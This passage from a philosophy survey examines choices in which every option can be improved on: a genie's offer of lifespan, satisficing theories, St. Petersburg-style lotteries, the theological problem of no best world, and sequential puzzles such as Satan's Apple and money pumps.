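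Schmidtz also tries to explain why people have modest ambitions. Slote describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could possibly be. Schmidtz suggests that she may want time for other things, or may find it easier to work toward a concrete goal. The modest goal might also be a step toward a higher one. None of these reasons applies to someone who only has to say a number. Schmidtz adds that a person might prefer moderation for its own sake. But if the historian does, a very long life has a drawback for her. If that drawback eventually outweighed the extra years, some number would be best, and hers would no longer be a case where more is always better.

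Schmidtz discusses one ever-better case, the EverBetter Wine. He thinks a rational owner would simply drink it at some point. She might decide to drink it by the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve. She can't defend choosing that day over the next, but she can defend picking a day, because otherwise she would remain undecided forever. So Schmidtz seems to side with Pollock and Slote, as Tucker says. Kraay had expected him to side with Sorensen.

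In the lifespan offer, Schmidtz's argument shows that naming some number is better than naming none, but it permits every number, including 1. The argument also depends on how we group the options. The historian could instead compare "name a number above 1,000" with "name a smaller number or none", and the first is clearly better. The same is true if she replaces 1,000 with a million. Schmidtz doesn't explain why the historian should consider only the choice between naming a number and refusing.

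He offers some consolation to people who must choose among goals they can't compare. They often grow into their choice, which may eventually seem the best one to them. The historian might be happy with her choice for decades, but at eighty she would presumably still like another good year.

### Ends that people achieve by doing enough

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum doesn't think a rational person must aim at a global optimum, but he also rejects a general rule that lets people choose anything good enough. That rule would let someone choose the worse of two ice creams even if they cost the same and were equally fattening. Maximizers can accept the more plausible claim that people may settle for enough in special circumstances, such as when holding out for a better price would cause months of anxiety, because avoiding anxiety is one of the things people want. Tenenbaum looks for a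 case in which even a perfectly rational person with unlimited powers of calculation has to settle for enough.

Tenenbaum's answer, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, relies on what he calls indeterminate ends. These are long-term ends that nobody can achieve in a single moment and that leave partly open what counts as achieving them. For example, a woman wants to run a marathon but also loves to sing. At any moment she would rather sing than train, and one more second of singing won't affect whether she is ready for the race. But if she always chooses to sing, she will never run the marathon, which she finds unacceptable.

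Tenenbaum concludes that she would then have acted irrationally over the whole period, even though she may not have acted irrationally at any moment in it. To be rational, she must sometimes train when she would rather sing, but she doesn't have to do so at any particular moment. The blog post *Rational powers in action III instrumental rationality and indeterminate ends* states more generally that how rational someone is at each moment doesn't settle how rational she is over the whole period.

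The singer can't pursue both ends without limit, so she has to revise them. She could aim at enough singing for someone who is also training, and enough training for someone who also sings. She can't aim at the most singing compatible with the marathon, because another instant of singing would never make a difference, or at least not one she could detect. She succeeds if she does enough of both, though Tenenbaum thinks "enough" has no precise threshold here. He suggests, roughly, choosing an option that achieves an end acceptably without preventing one from achieving one's other ends acceptably.

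His argument doesn't easily apply to the lifespan offer. The historian names her number all at once, and the genie's options are more like the two ice creams, since she can compare them directly and none requires more of her than another. The singer had to limit her singing because it left less time for training, but a longer life would give the historian more time for everything she wants to do.

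Tenenbaum's rule is still useful. The historian can ask whether a given number of years would let her write her book, raise a family and do enough singing. One year would not, eighty years might, and a thousand would. So unlike Schmidtz's comparison with refusing, the rule permits large numbers and excludes the smallest. It also doesn't require an exact minimum, so she doesn't have to explain why 79 years would be unacceptable if 80 are enough. But Tenenbaum's objection about the ice cream still applies to her, because she could have named a larger number without giving anything up.

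### Unlimited aims and very low ones

The sister, who wants as many years as possible, has no aspiration level. Many ordinary ends are also unlimited. Tenenbaum contrasts wanting to run a marathon with wanting to be a marathon runner, who finishes one race and starts training for the next. Singing has no natural finishing point either. Someone with an end like this can always use another year, so her aims don't determine how many years are enough.

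The sister could change her aims. Tenenbaum thinks rationality requires people to revise ends they can't pursue together, but that it doesn't require any particular revision. The sister has only one end, but no option achieves it, so she might similarly replace it with "enough years". She would still have to decide how many are enough. If she adopted the new aim just to escape her difficulty, she would not be satisficing in Tucker's strict sense, because she would not want that number of years purely for its own sake. A standard based on aims therefore helps the historian but not her sister, even though the sister wants a long life more than the historian does.

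Suppose someone wants just one more year. Naming 1 achieves her aim. If rationality requires only that, she has made no mistake, even though she could have had a thousand years just as easily.

We might criticize her by pointing to the other things she wants. If she has a young son and hopes to see him grow up, one year is not enough. Schmidtz would tell her to consider her life as a whole, and Tenenbaum's rule excludes a choice that prevents her from achieving her other ends. But perhaps all her aims are equally modest because she has always expected to die young. Then one year may be enough for everything she wants, and neither Schmidtz nor Tenenbaum can say she asked for too little.

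Tucker separates satisficing from *appropriate* satisficing. Whether someone satisfices depends on her aims, but on the view he sets out, whether she does so appropriately depends on whether she flourishes in the option she takes. The person who names one year may therefore be satisficing inappropriately. That verdict is sensible, but it rests on a fixed level of goodness rather than on her aims.

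A satisficer could use both standards, with a fixed minimum to rule out very low answers and the person's aims to decide how far above it she should go. The minimum could then be fairly low, because the historian's aims would explain the request for eighty years. The sister would still have no answer unless the satisficer let her ignore her aim and name any number above the minimum.

### When the years belong to someone else

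Suppose the genie will give the years to a stranger, and the historian only has to name the number. If she wants the stranger to have five years and doesn't care about any more, naming 5 achieves her aim, but that hardly justifies her choice. We might think it was up to her to name 80 for herself, because she was the one who went without the extra years. Here the stranger goes without them and hasn't agreed to it.

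Dreier seems to see more room for satisficing in ethics than in rational choice, judging by the title of his 2004 chapter, *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*. Tucker classes the chapter among works that usually defend only motivated submaximization. That would be more plausible in ethics because helping others often requires personal sacrifice, which can count against doing as much good as possible. But the historian sacrifices nothing by naming a larger number for the stranger, so she can't appeal to that kind of reason.

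The stranger's own aims are more relevant. If he asks for eighty years and firmly refuses more, the historian can respect his wishes by naming eighty. If he asks for five because he has never imagined having more, she should at least tell him what the genie can do. If the stranger is a baby, he has no such aims yet, so she needs another standard.

How much the stranger's aims matter may also depend on what makes the years good. Hurka argues that a principle can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. Nietzsche thought that society should maximize the excellence of its few most excellent members. Hurka finds this at least intelligible, but he sees no appeal in maximizing the happiness of the happiest people. He finds satisficing with a fixed level very attractive when the values are subjective. The stranger's view of how many years are enough seems important if they are good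 because he enjoys them, but less so if they are good because of what he would discover or create, since he might want to stop just before his best work.

If the genie gives the same number of years to everyone in a village, the historian can try to satisfy all of them by naming the largest number that anyone wants. This works only if nobody in the village is like her sister.

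## How should an agent pick among the good-enough options?

Suppose the historian has decided that eighty good years is enough. She may now name 80, 81, 82 or any larger number. Like the full list, these options include no best one, because a larger number is always better. She has to name a number without a decisive reason for choosing that one.

Arntzenius and colleagues ask what would cause someone to request one lifespan instead of another, and they compare this person to Buridan's ass, which also had to choose without a decisive reason. They don't find the question especially new, because we already accept that an ass between two equally good bales of hay will go to one of them before it starves.

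They are probably right about what people can bring themselves to do. A shopper easily takes one can of soup from a row of identical cans. But the ass can justify its pick in a way that the historian can't. Neither bale is better, so the ass loses nothing by going left instead of right. If someone adds a carrot to the right-hand bale, the ass has a reason to go right. The historian always has a reason like that to pick a different option, because the options are like an endless row of bales, each with one more carrot than the last.

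She can treat her options as interchangeable, like the bales of hay in front of Buridan's ass, only if her good-enough level entitles her to ignore the extra years above it. Even then, she needs a way to choose a number. She could pick 100 because it is round, or 1,066 because she studies the Normans. Neither reason makes her number better than the next one, but either lets her choose. She could also pick a number at random.

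### Leaving the number to chance

Using a random device may be no less arbitrary than picking a favorite number, because the device must also favor some numbers over others. Ordinary probabilities can't be the same for every whole number, which is also why a threshold based on rank couldn't weight every number equally.

Equal infinitesimal chances avoid this problem but have odd results. In a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, God picks one of infinitely many numbered planets, and the Archangel Gabriel thinks that each has the same infinitesimal chance. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On the *n*th bet, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet *n* and otherwise wins 1/2ⁿ dollars. Each bet looks favorable because he is almost certain to win it. But if he takes them all, he pays $2 on one bet and wins less than $1 on all the others together. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute this loss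 to the assumption that he must take every bet that looks favorable on its own, and they don't conclude that his beliefs are unreasonable.

Equal chances would also make the historian unhappy with any result. Whatever number the device drew, even a billion, only finitely many numbers would be lower and infinitely many would be higher, so she would almost certainly do better by drawing again.

An ordinary device has to favor some numbers over others. The table describes three devices that always give the historian at least eighty years.

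| Device | Most likely result | At least 99% of results are no higher than | Average years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 + *n* years with chance 1/2ⁿ | 80 | 86 | 81 |
| 79 + *n* years with chance 1/(*n*(*n*+1)) | 80 | 178 | infinite |
| 79 + 2ⁿ years with chance 1/2ⁿ | 81 | 207 | infinite |

Every ordinary device has some number that its results rarely exceed. For example, the historian would almost always do better by naming 87 than by using the device in the first row. She could also ask for a device that adds a billion years to each result, then one that adds two billion. Choosing a device is therefore another ever-better case, and she has to pick one as arbitrarily as she would have picked a number.

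### Lotteries that beat every fixed number

Given the infinite averages in the table, a lottery might be better than any number of years the historian could name. Suppose she values every year equally. The genie offers to give her 2ⁿ years, where *n* is the number of coin tosses it takes to get heads, as in the St. Petersburg game.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, explain why such a lottery beats every sure amount. A shortened game that gives nothing if the first *n* tosses all land tails is worth *n* years, because each possible toss adds one year to the average. The full game never gives less and sometimes gives more, so it is worth more than *n* years. This is true for every *n*, so the lottery is better than a thousand years or a billion.

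A lottery with an infinite average prize still isn't a best option, because adding a year to every prize would improve it. The averages don't show the improvement, since both are infinite, but comparing the prizes one by one does. Allowing lotteries just gives the agent a new series of improvements above the old one.

A lottery with a finite average value can't beat every fixed number, because at least one of its prizes is worth as much as the average. She could match the average or do better by naming that number, and she could certainly beat it by naming the next one up. So a lottery can beat every fixed number only if there is no upper limit on the value she assigns to years. If *n* years are worth *n*/(*n*+1), for example, the coin lottery is worth about 0.76, which is less than the 0.8 she gets from four certain years.

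The coin lottery is worth more than any level the historian could set, but it will probably disappoint her. She has an even chance of getting only two years and one chance in 64 of getting eighty or more. A satisficer with a fixed level must therefore say whether the level applies to the lottery or to the years it yields. The historian can avoid this problem by asking the genie to add eighty years to every prize.

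Russell and Isaacs describe a more serious difficulty for people who value such lotteries this highly. Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a coin lottery with dollar prizes. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate lottery of the same kind in exchange for her ticket, so Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had won, since every possible prize is finite.

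Russell and Isaacs think this counts against Lin's preferences. They don't think it especially blameworthy to choose an option that another beats when every option is beaten by some other. The historian is in this position whatever number she names. But Lin could have stayed at home with her ticket. That was sure to leave her $50 better off than traveling and keeping the ticket, and no other plan was sure to beat it.

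### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have argued at length about whether an agent may pick like this, because a perfect creator would face the same problem if every world could be better. Kraay presents the difficulty as four claims that can't all be true:

1. *No best world.* For every world, there is a better one.
2. *Product to act.* If the result of a being's world-making act could have been better, then, other things being equal, the act could have been morally or rationally better.
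3. *Act to agent.* If the act could have been morally or rationally better, then, other things being equal, the being could have been better.
4. *Unsurpassable being.* There could be a being that nothing could possibly surpass in power, knowledge, goodness or rationality.

If there is no best world, whatever the being creates could have been better. Product to Act then implies that the being could have acted better, and Act to Agent implies that the being itself could have been better, so it was not unsurpassable. Creating nothing doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a world that contains only the creator is still a world, and others are better. Creating infinitely many universes doesn't avoid it either. Kraay discusses Timothy O'Connor's proposal that God might create an infinite collection of universes, each above a fixed level of goodness, but O'Connor accepts that there is no best collection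 because there is no largest infinite number.

Critics such as Rowe reject the fourth claim if there is no best world. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) reply in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* with a story about Jove, who is good, all-powerful and all-knowing. He rejects some worlds, such as those in which someone's life is not worth living or some horror serves no greater good. He then numbers the remaining worlds from the worst upward and builds a device that picks a number at random. When he pushes the button, the device picks 777, and world 777 comes into being.

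They then ask whether anyone in Jove's position could do anything to show that he or she was morally better than Jove. Someone who created nothing would not be better, because an empty world is not preferable to one full of creatures who are as happy as they could be, and an unsurpassably good being would want others to love. Juno, who uses an exact copy of the device and gets world 999, is luckier than Jove but not morally better.

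Thor creates world 888 without a device. Jove also compared worlds before leaving the choice to chance. He saw that 888 was better than 777, that 999 was better than 888, and that he would never create anything if he always held out for something better. His comparison weakens the case for admiring Thor more because he chose deliberately, as we would think better of a parent who compared schools for her son than of one who left the matter to chance. Thor might prefer world 888 because he likes its waterfalls, but Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder don't think acting on such a preference makes him more rational than Jove.

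They eventually admit that Jove doesn't need the device. If there are infinitely many devices he could build, he may need another device to choose among them, and so on. At some point he must pick arbitrarily, and if he may do that, he could have picked world 777 without a device.

This admission weakens the comparison with Juno. Jove controls which device he builds, even though he can't control what it selects. Suppose his device gives world *n* a chance of 1/(*n*(*n*+1)). It has an even chance of selecting world 1, the worst he is willing to accept, and only one chance in 777 of selecting world 777 or a better one. An all-powerful being could just as easily have built a device that adds a million to the number drawn. Jove can't blame bad luck for his use of the weaker device, so his only defense is that he had to pick something.

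### Does a better result show a better agent?

*Remarks on Jove and Thor* (2008) reports that Rowe thinks Thor is morally better than Jove. Rowe relies on the principle that an all-knowing creator who could have made a better world could be morally surpassed. Langtry notes that Rowe argues for this principle but admits he is far from proving it. According to Rowe, any being that knowingly does something less good than it could falls short of being the best possible being.

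Langtry points out that "do something less good" could mean producing a worse result or performing a worse act. If the historian names 80 instead of 81, she gets a worse result. But Rowe can't assume that she has also performed a worse act, because that is what Product to Act is supposed to establish.

Product to Act is fairly plausible for the lifespan offer if it only ranks acts. Someone who asks for two years acts better than someone who asks for one, as Arntzenius and colleagues say. Act to Agent is harder to believe. Suppose the historian is equally willing to say 80 or 81, and happens to say 80. She would have been no wiser or kinder if she had said 81, because her aims and the care she took would have been the same.

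Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder make a similar point about two drunk drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other gets home safely by luck. They argue that even if the driver who killed the child did something wrong that the other did not, this alone doesn't make him a worse person. Kraay takes them to reject Product to Act without challenging Act to Agent, but their argument about the drivers counts against Act to Agent. Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, also rejects Rowe's main premise, arguing that God is subject to something like moral luck.

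A large difference between two people's choices can still reveal something about them. Suppose a father can choose how many good years his daughter will have and says 2, while a mother given the same offer says 1,000. Unless he misunderstood the offer, he seems to have cared less or thought less than she did. In *Response to Hasker*, Rowe (2005) uses a similar case to argue against the principle that failing to do better is a defect only if one could have done one's best. Rowe argues that a creator who faced an endless series of better and better worlds and deliberately made the least good one would show itself to be less than perfect.

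Rowe seems right about this case, and we can criticize the father even though no answer was best. His answer counts against him because we can explain it only by some failure of care or attention. It doesn't follow that every answer reveals a defect. The mother could have said 1,001, but we can explain why she didn't without supposing that she loved her daughter too little.

A critic of Jove could compare the worst world each creator would accept instead of the worlds they actually created. Jove was willing to accept world 1, since his device might have selected it. Suppose Thor would accept nothing below world 888. His higher minimum isn't due to luck, and it may show that he cares more about his creatures. But another creator could refuse anything below world 1,000, and for any minimum there is a higher one. If a higher minimum always makes a creator better, then no creator is unsurpassable.

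Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder imagine a creator, Jac, who discards the worse "half" of the acceptable worlds before using the device. (An endless list has no worse half, but he could discard the first million.) They reply that if Jac has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it again, so he will never create anything. Their argument shows that Jac should stop raising his minimum at some point, but not that he was wrong to raise it at all. The historian would be foolish to keep raising her level forever, but it still makes sense for her to raise it from one year to eighty.

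In a more recent reply, *Improvable Creations*, van Inwagen (2024) rejects even the version about minimums. He supposes that God might leave it to chance which of several worlds becomes actual, and restates Rowe's principle to say that if God could have guaranteed a higher minimum degree of goodness, there could be a morally better being. Van Inwagen sees no reason to believe this. He prefers the principle that if there is a best thing God can do, God can't do anything less good. Like the cautious form of maximizing, this principle doesn't apply when there is no best option.

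Van Inwagen illustrates his view with Susan, whose friends call her a perfect mother. The Devil tells her to pick any probability above zero, and her son will come to a bad end with that probability. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller one, but he thinks this is irrelevant to whether she is a perfect mother.

Van Inwagen changes the story to answer the objection that Susan can make the risk small enough not to matter. In the new version, the Devil has already multiplied the son's risk by some enormous number, capping the probability at 1, and will divide it by any number Susan names. She doesn't know what number he used, so she can't tell whether her answer makes the risk negligible, and a larger number would always be better. Van Inwagen still thinks she can be a perfect mother, because that depends on what she is like and not on which other numbers she could have named.

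This is convincing if Susan names the largest number she can think of. If she says 2, we would wonder whether she was a perfect mother. Van Inwagen could agree, since an answer of 2 might reveal that she is careless or indifferent, which are facts about what she is like. So the existence of a better option doesn't by itself count against an agent, but her choice may still be evidence about her. Likewise, Thor's minimum of 888 makes him better than Jove only if it shows that he cares more, and a creator who already cares as much as possible could presumably settle on either minimum.

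### Is permission enough for a perfect being?

Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, examined three published replies to Rowe, including the story of Jove. He found none decisive, but he also thought Rowe's argument needed more defense. In later work, he complains that Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder simply assume that an unsurpassable being is possible, which is the claim in dispute. This is a little harsh, since they support the claim by comparing Jove with several rivals. But they can't consider every possible rival, and they concede that they may have missed some.

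Kraay also explains why he doubts that defenses of human satisficing would apply to God. Simon's searcher has limited knowledge, whereas believers take God to know all his options. Slote praises the moderation of someone who turns down a snack because she is already satisfied, but it would hardly be moderate for God to create a far worse world when a better one would require nothing more of him. Even if some other defense did apply, it would show only that God may satisfice, not that he would remain unsurpassable if he did.

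Tucker replies on behalf of theists that God can aim at the best and choose less only because there is no best, so he need not satisfice in the strict sense. Tucker also doubts that such a choice must fall short of perfection. Going beyond duty usually involves sacrifice, but God would sacrifice nothing by making a better world, so the idea hardly applies. Most writers on rationality don't distinguish being rational from being perfectly rational, and Sorensen explicitly equates them. Slote does distinguish rationality from ideal rationality, but Tucker holds that choosing an arbitrarily high option can be ideally rational when no option is best. He accepts that this position is controversial and claims only that it is a respectable one for a theist to rely on.

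Tucker's theist also has a harder case to make because the creator would sacrifice nothing by making a better world. We often excuse people from doing more good when it would require a sacrifice, but this creator has no such excuse. He can still say that he would have faced the same criticism whatever he made. That may clear him of blame, but Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder also need Jove's choice to be consistent with perfect goodness, so they have to reject one of the principles that connect the result to the agent.

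### Drawing a line where no amount is least

In van Inwagen's earlier work on evil, God must draw an arbitrary line because no amount of evil is the least he needs. This mirrors the lifespan offer, except that the options become ever less bad instead of ever better. Kraay (2014), in *Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil*, explains that van Inwagen claims only that, for all we know, there is no minimum. If there is none, God will allow some unnecessary evil wherever he draws the line.

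In one of van Inwagen's analogies, a judge must decide whether to send a criminal to prison for ten years or slightly less. Van Inwagen thinks no sentence is the shortest that would deter others, so the judge may choose an arbitrary one within reason. Tucker sees no important difference between this kind of case and the genie's offer. If we may cause some suffering for a worthy end, and no amount is the least that would achieve it, we may choose arbitrarily among the low amounts.

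If a sentence one second shorter always deterred equally well, the judge could start at ten years, subtract a second about 315 million times, and conclude that no prison at all would deter just as well. The reductions must therefore get smaller, or "enough to deter" must be vague. Another of van Inwagen's analogies has the same problem. Doctors have too little medicine to save all of a thousand sick children, and if they divide it equally, every dose will be too small and all the children will die. Van Inwagen thinks that no number of deaths is the least they must accept. But the doctors can choose among only 1,001 numbers of children to treat, so if they can rank these options completely and without cycles, one of them is best.

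Michael Schrynemakers thinks van Inwagen's real point is about vagueness. God might need a very tall prophet, for instance, even though no exact height is the minimum for being very tall. Kraay replies that God would have no reason to choose a borderline amount of suffering when he could choose one that was definitely enough. Vagueness alone doesn't settle the remaining question of whether some amount is the least that is definitely enough.

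Schrynemakers and others also object that suffering can't shrink forever, because at some point a creature can no longer feel the difference. Andrew Cullison replies that there is no limit to how sensitive God could have made us. Kraay develops this into a story in which God could achieve his purposes with less suffering by sharpening creatures' senses, but is permitted to leave them as they are because he could always sharpen them further. But that doesn't justify leaving them as they are, any more than being able to name a larger number justifies refusing the genie's offer.

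According to Kraay, most critics allow that God might permit some unnecessary evil but argue that the world contains far too much of it. Kraay sets this objection aside because it concedes van Inwagen's main point, but it is stronger here than it would be for the lifespan offer. Years of life can increase without limit, whereas suffering can't fall below zero. If we can measure suffering on an ordinary scale, the sufficient amounts have a greatest lower bound, and God could come as close to it as he liked. Suppose that any prison sentence longer than five years deters equally well, but five years is not enough. There is no shortest sentence that works, but a judge can come within a second of five years, so he can't justify a ten-year sentence by saying that he had to stop somewhere.

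So the lack of a least amount of suffering that would serve God's purposes excuses only a small excess. Van Inwagen can reply that those purposes require a vast amount of suffering, because people must learn what it means to live apart from God. The amount we see might then be close to the limit. But in that case most of the suffering would be necessary, and the difficulty of drawing a line would explain very little of it.

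## What changes when the choice is made step by step?

The genie in the lifespan offer asks for a single choice. Other ever-better cases involve a series of small choices, such as when the owner of EverBetter Wine decides each morning whether to open the bottle. An agent who takes every improvement in such a series can end up with the worst result.

In "Trumped", an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald has arrived in Purgatory and will stay there forever unless he accepts a deal from God. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening, before Donald has been to Heaven, God offers him two more days there if he first spends another day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

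Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Donald accepts *k* deals and then declines, he spends *k* days in Hell and 2*k* days in Heaven, for a total of *k*, so one more deal always adds 1. But he gets his days in Heaven only after he declines a deal. If he never declines, he spends every day in Hell and would have done better to accept no deals at all. This happens because his days in Heaven are delayed. If God sent him to Heaven for two days straight after each day in Hell, he could accept every deal and spend two days out of every three in Heaven.

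Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. A day in Hell is worthwhile if he will eventually stop accepting deals, but it gains him nothing if he never will. They don't say which deals he should accept, because that depends on details missing from the story, such as whether God would come back after a refusal.

In a related puzzle, "Rouble Trouble", the Bank of Russia makes Donald infinitely many offers between noon and 1:00. At noon it offers him ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It offers the next ten on the same terms at 12:30, ten more at 12:45, and so on. If he accepts every offer, he has 9*n* roubles after *n* offers. But at 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and each later rouble in its turn.

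### Satan's Apple

Donald could have avoided ruin by thinking ahead, but that may not be enough in Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take and eat whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

Satan tells Eve to consider piece 1 by itself. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, so she might as well have more apple. Taking piece 1 therefore *dominates* refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever else she does. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

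Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to the story. Piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 is a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and leaving the Garden is worth −10. The first *n* pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises toward 1 as *n* grows. The whole apple is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so she would do better to take nothing.

Suppose Eve must decide all at once, by handing Satan a list of the pieces she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues say that dominance doesn't require her to list every piece, because that list is worse than an empty one. Dominance did settle the choice of pants from a finite wardrobe, but Eve has no best list, because she can improve any finite list by adding a piece. She is in the same position as the person with the lifespan offer, and Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she take some very large finite number of pieces.

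Meacham uses a satisficing rule for such choices. The agent must choose an act with the highest expected utility if there is one. If there isn't, she may choose any act whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of the supremum, or at least 10ⁿ if there is no finite supremum, for some large *n*. The threshold is therefore comparative when values are bounded and absolute when they are not. If *n* is 3, Eve may ask for the first ten pieces, which fall short of the supremum by 1/1,024. If Donald could choose the number of deals in advance, he would have to choose at least 1,000. Meacham adopts the rule for convenience and doesn't defend it. Changing the unit of utility would change which acts it permits.

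### Binding oneself to a plan

Satan could instead offer the pieces one at a time. In Meacham's version, he offers the first after a minute and halves the wait before each one after that, so Eve has answered every offer within two minutes.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that what she should do depends partly on whether she can bind herself, which means fixing her future choices so that she can't revise them. If she can, she might commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. That would keep her in the Garden, but committing to a million and one pieces would have been better. Binding turns the series back into a single choice among plans, none of which is best.

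People often bind themselves because they expect their preferences to change. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would lure him into danger. Eve needs to bind herself even though her preferences never change, because she will always want another piece.

A milder way to keep to a plan is to attach a penalty to abandoning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the examples of a retirement fund with a penalty for withdrawals and a promise to a concerned friend. On Meacham's numbers, a penalty of 0.001 would be enough for Eve, because once she has ten pieces, the rest of the apple is worth less than that to her. Donald would need something stronger, because each further deal is worth another day to him. However large a one-off penalty is, he could more than make up for it by accepting enough further deals before he stops.

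Whatever method Eve uses must also be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit James Dreier with pointing out that even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin her. Suppose she resolves to refuse every piece, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one anyway. Over infinitely many offers, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

### Can a series of rational choices be ruinous?

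If Eve can't bind herself, Arntzenius and colleagues think her choice should depend on how she expects it to affect her later ones. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. If she is instead sure that she can't influence her later choices, she should treat them as fixed and, by Satan's argument, take piece 1. They conclude that if she is sure of this at every offer, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden.

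Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her. When Satan offers piece 1,000,001, she can change her mind, and the piece would give her more apple without affecting what she does later. So she takes it, and she has the same reason to take the next.

To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding whether to take one piece. Advisor 37 wants what is best for Eve and knows that his choice won't affect anyone else's. Whatever the others do, piece 37 gives her more apple, so he should take it. The other advisors should do the same, so Eve loses the Garden even though none of them has made a mistake.

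Advisor 37 might think that the others reason as he does, so that his refusing his piece would be evidence that they had refused theirs. Under evidential decision theory, that is a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues accept causal decision theory, under which only the effects of his choice matter.

One could object that no advisor controls the combined result, whereas Eve makes every choice herself and can see where her choices lead. Tenenbaum thinks a person can act irrationally over a period without acting irrationally at any moment in it, and he could say this of Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues reject such judgments. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm for the whole series would have no motivational force. In their view, people like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

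Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about options. He argues that a person's only options are the decisions she can make now, and that what she ought to do depends only on her present state of mind. We therefore can't judge a sequence of actions as rational or irrational. On this view, Eve can decide now to stop at a million pieces, but deciding is of little use if she expects to change her mind later.

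One could also resist the conclusion by denying that Eve must take all the pieces just because she must take each one. Bacon (2011) uses other infinite sequences of choices to argue that rationality can require an act at each point without requiring the whole series of acts. Defenders of rational dilemmas say much the same about conflicting promises. But the distinction won't help Eve much, because she still loses the Garden if she does what rationality requires at each offer.

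### Does inability to bind excuse the theory?

Meacham rejects the excuse that Eve's troubles come from her inability to bind herself. The excuse relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He replies that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Good advice for her doesn't make up for bad advice to the Eve who lacks those options. Omniscience would also help Eve, but we wouldn't excuse a theory's bad advice because she lacks it.

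Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If no decision rule could avoid the bad result without binding, that result wouldn't count against any particular rule. But he thinks some rules can avoid it, and he constructs one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to compare complete strategies, which specify what to do in every decision she could face, and to judge them from the viewpoint she had at the outset. The score of a strategy *S* is

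CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) · *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* ranges over the ways things could go, *iu*(*w*) is how much she initially valued *w*, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is how likely she initially thought *w* was if she followed *S*. At each decision, she does what the highest-scoring strategy prescribes, which is in effect what she would have bound herself to do.

Eve has no highest-scoring strategy, so she also needs Meacham's satisficing rule. Together, the two rules permit her to stop at some point but don't ensure that she will, and Meacham claims only that they permit it. Taking exactly a million pieces is a good-enough strategy, but when Satan offers the next piece, so is taking exactly a million and one. She could follow a good-enough strategy at every offer and still take the whole apple, because she could keep switching strategies.

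To prevent this, she needs a reason to stick with her plan. According to Meacham, theories from the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can provide one. Under certain conditions, these theories require someone who has planned to stop at some point to stop there.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Bratman thinks that rationality favors keeping to a plan unless there is a problem with it, and that we should generally avoid changing our plans in ways we will regret. Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating serves her concerns best, even if it sometimes requires an act that doesn't serve them. If Eve extends her plan whenever another piece is available, she loses the Garden, so they can tell her to keep to her original plan. She could reply that she wants to extend it only once, which would give her more apple and cause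 no regret. To answer her, they have to explain why she should judge this one change by what would happen if she always made such changes.

These theories have odd results in other cases. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, so drinking would then gain you nothing. Gauthier and McClennen think that if it made sense to plan to drink it, you should drink it, which many people find implausible. Meacham admits that under his rule, an alcoholic should sometimes go to a bar where she will probably drink, because going and staying sober is the better strategy.

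Standard decision theory has an awkward result too, because in Satan's Apple it recommends following a different rule. A causal decision theorist who can't bind herself expects to lose the Garden. She knows before Satan's first offer that, by her own standards, she would do much better as someone who takes only the first hundred pieces, so her loss isn't due to bad luck.

### What Satan's Apple does to money pumps

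Philosophers often use a *money pump* to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and $100, and he will pay a dollar each time he can trade for a computer he prefers. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C. He now has the computer he started with and $97.

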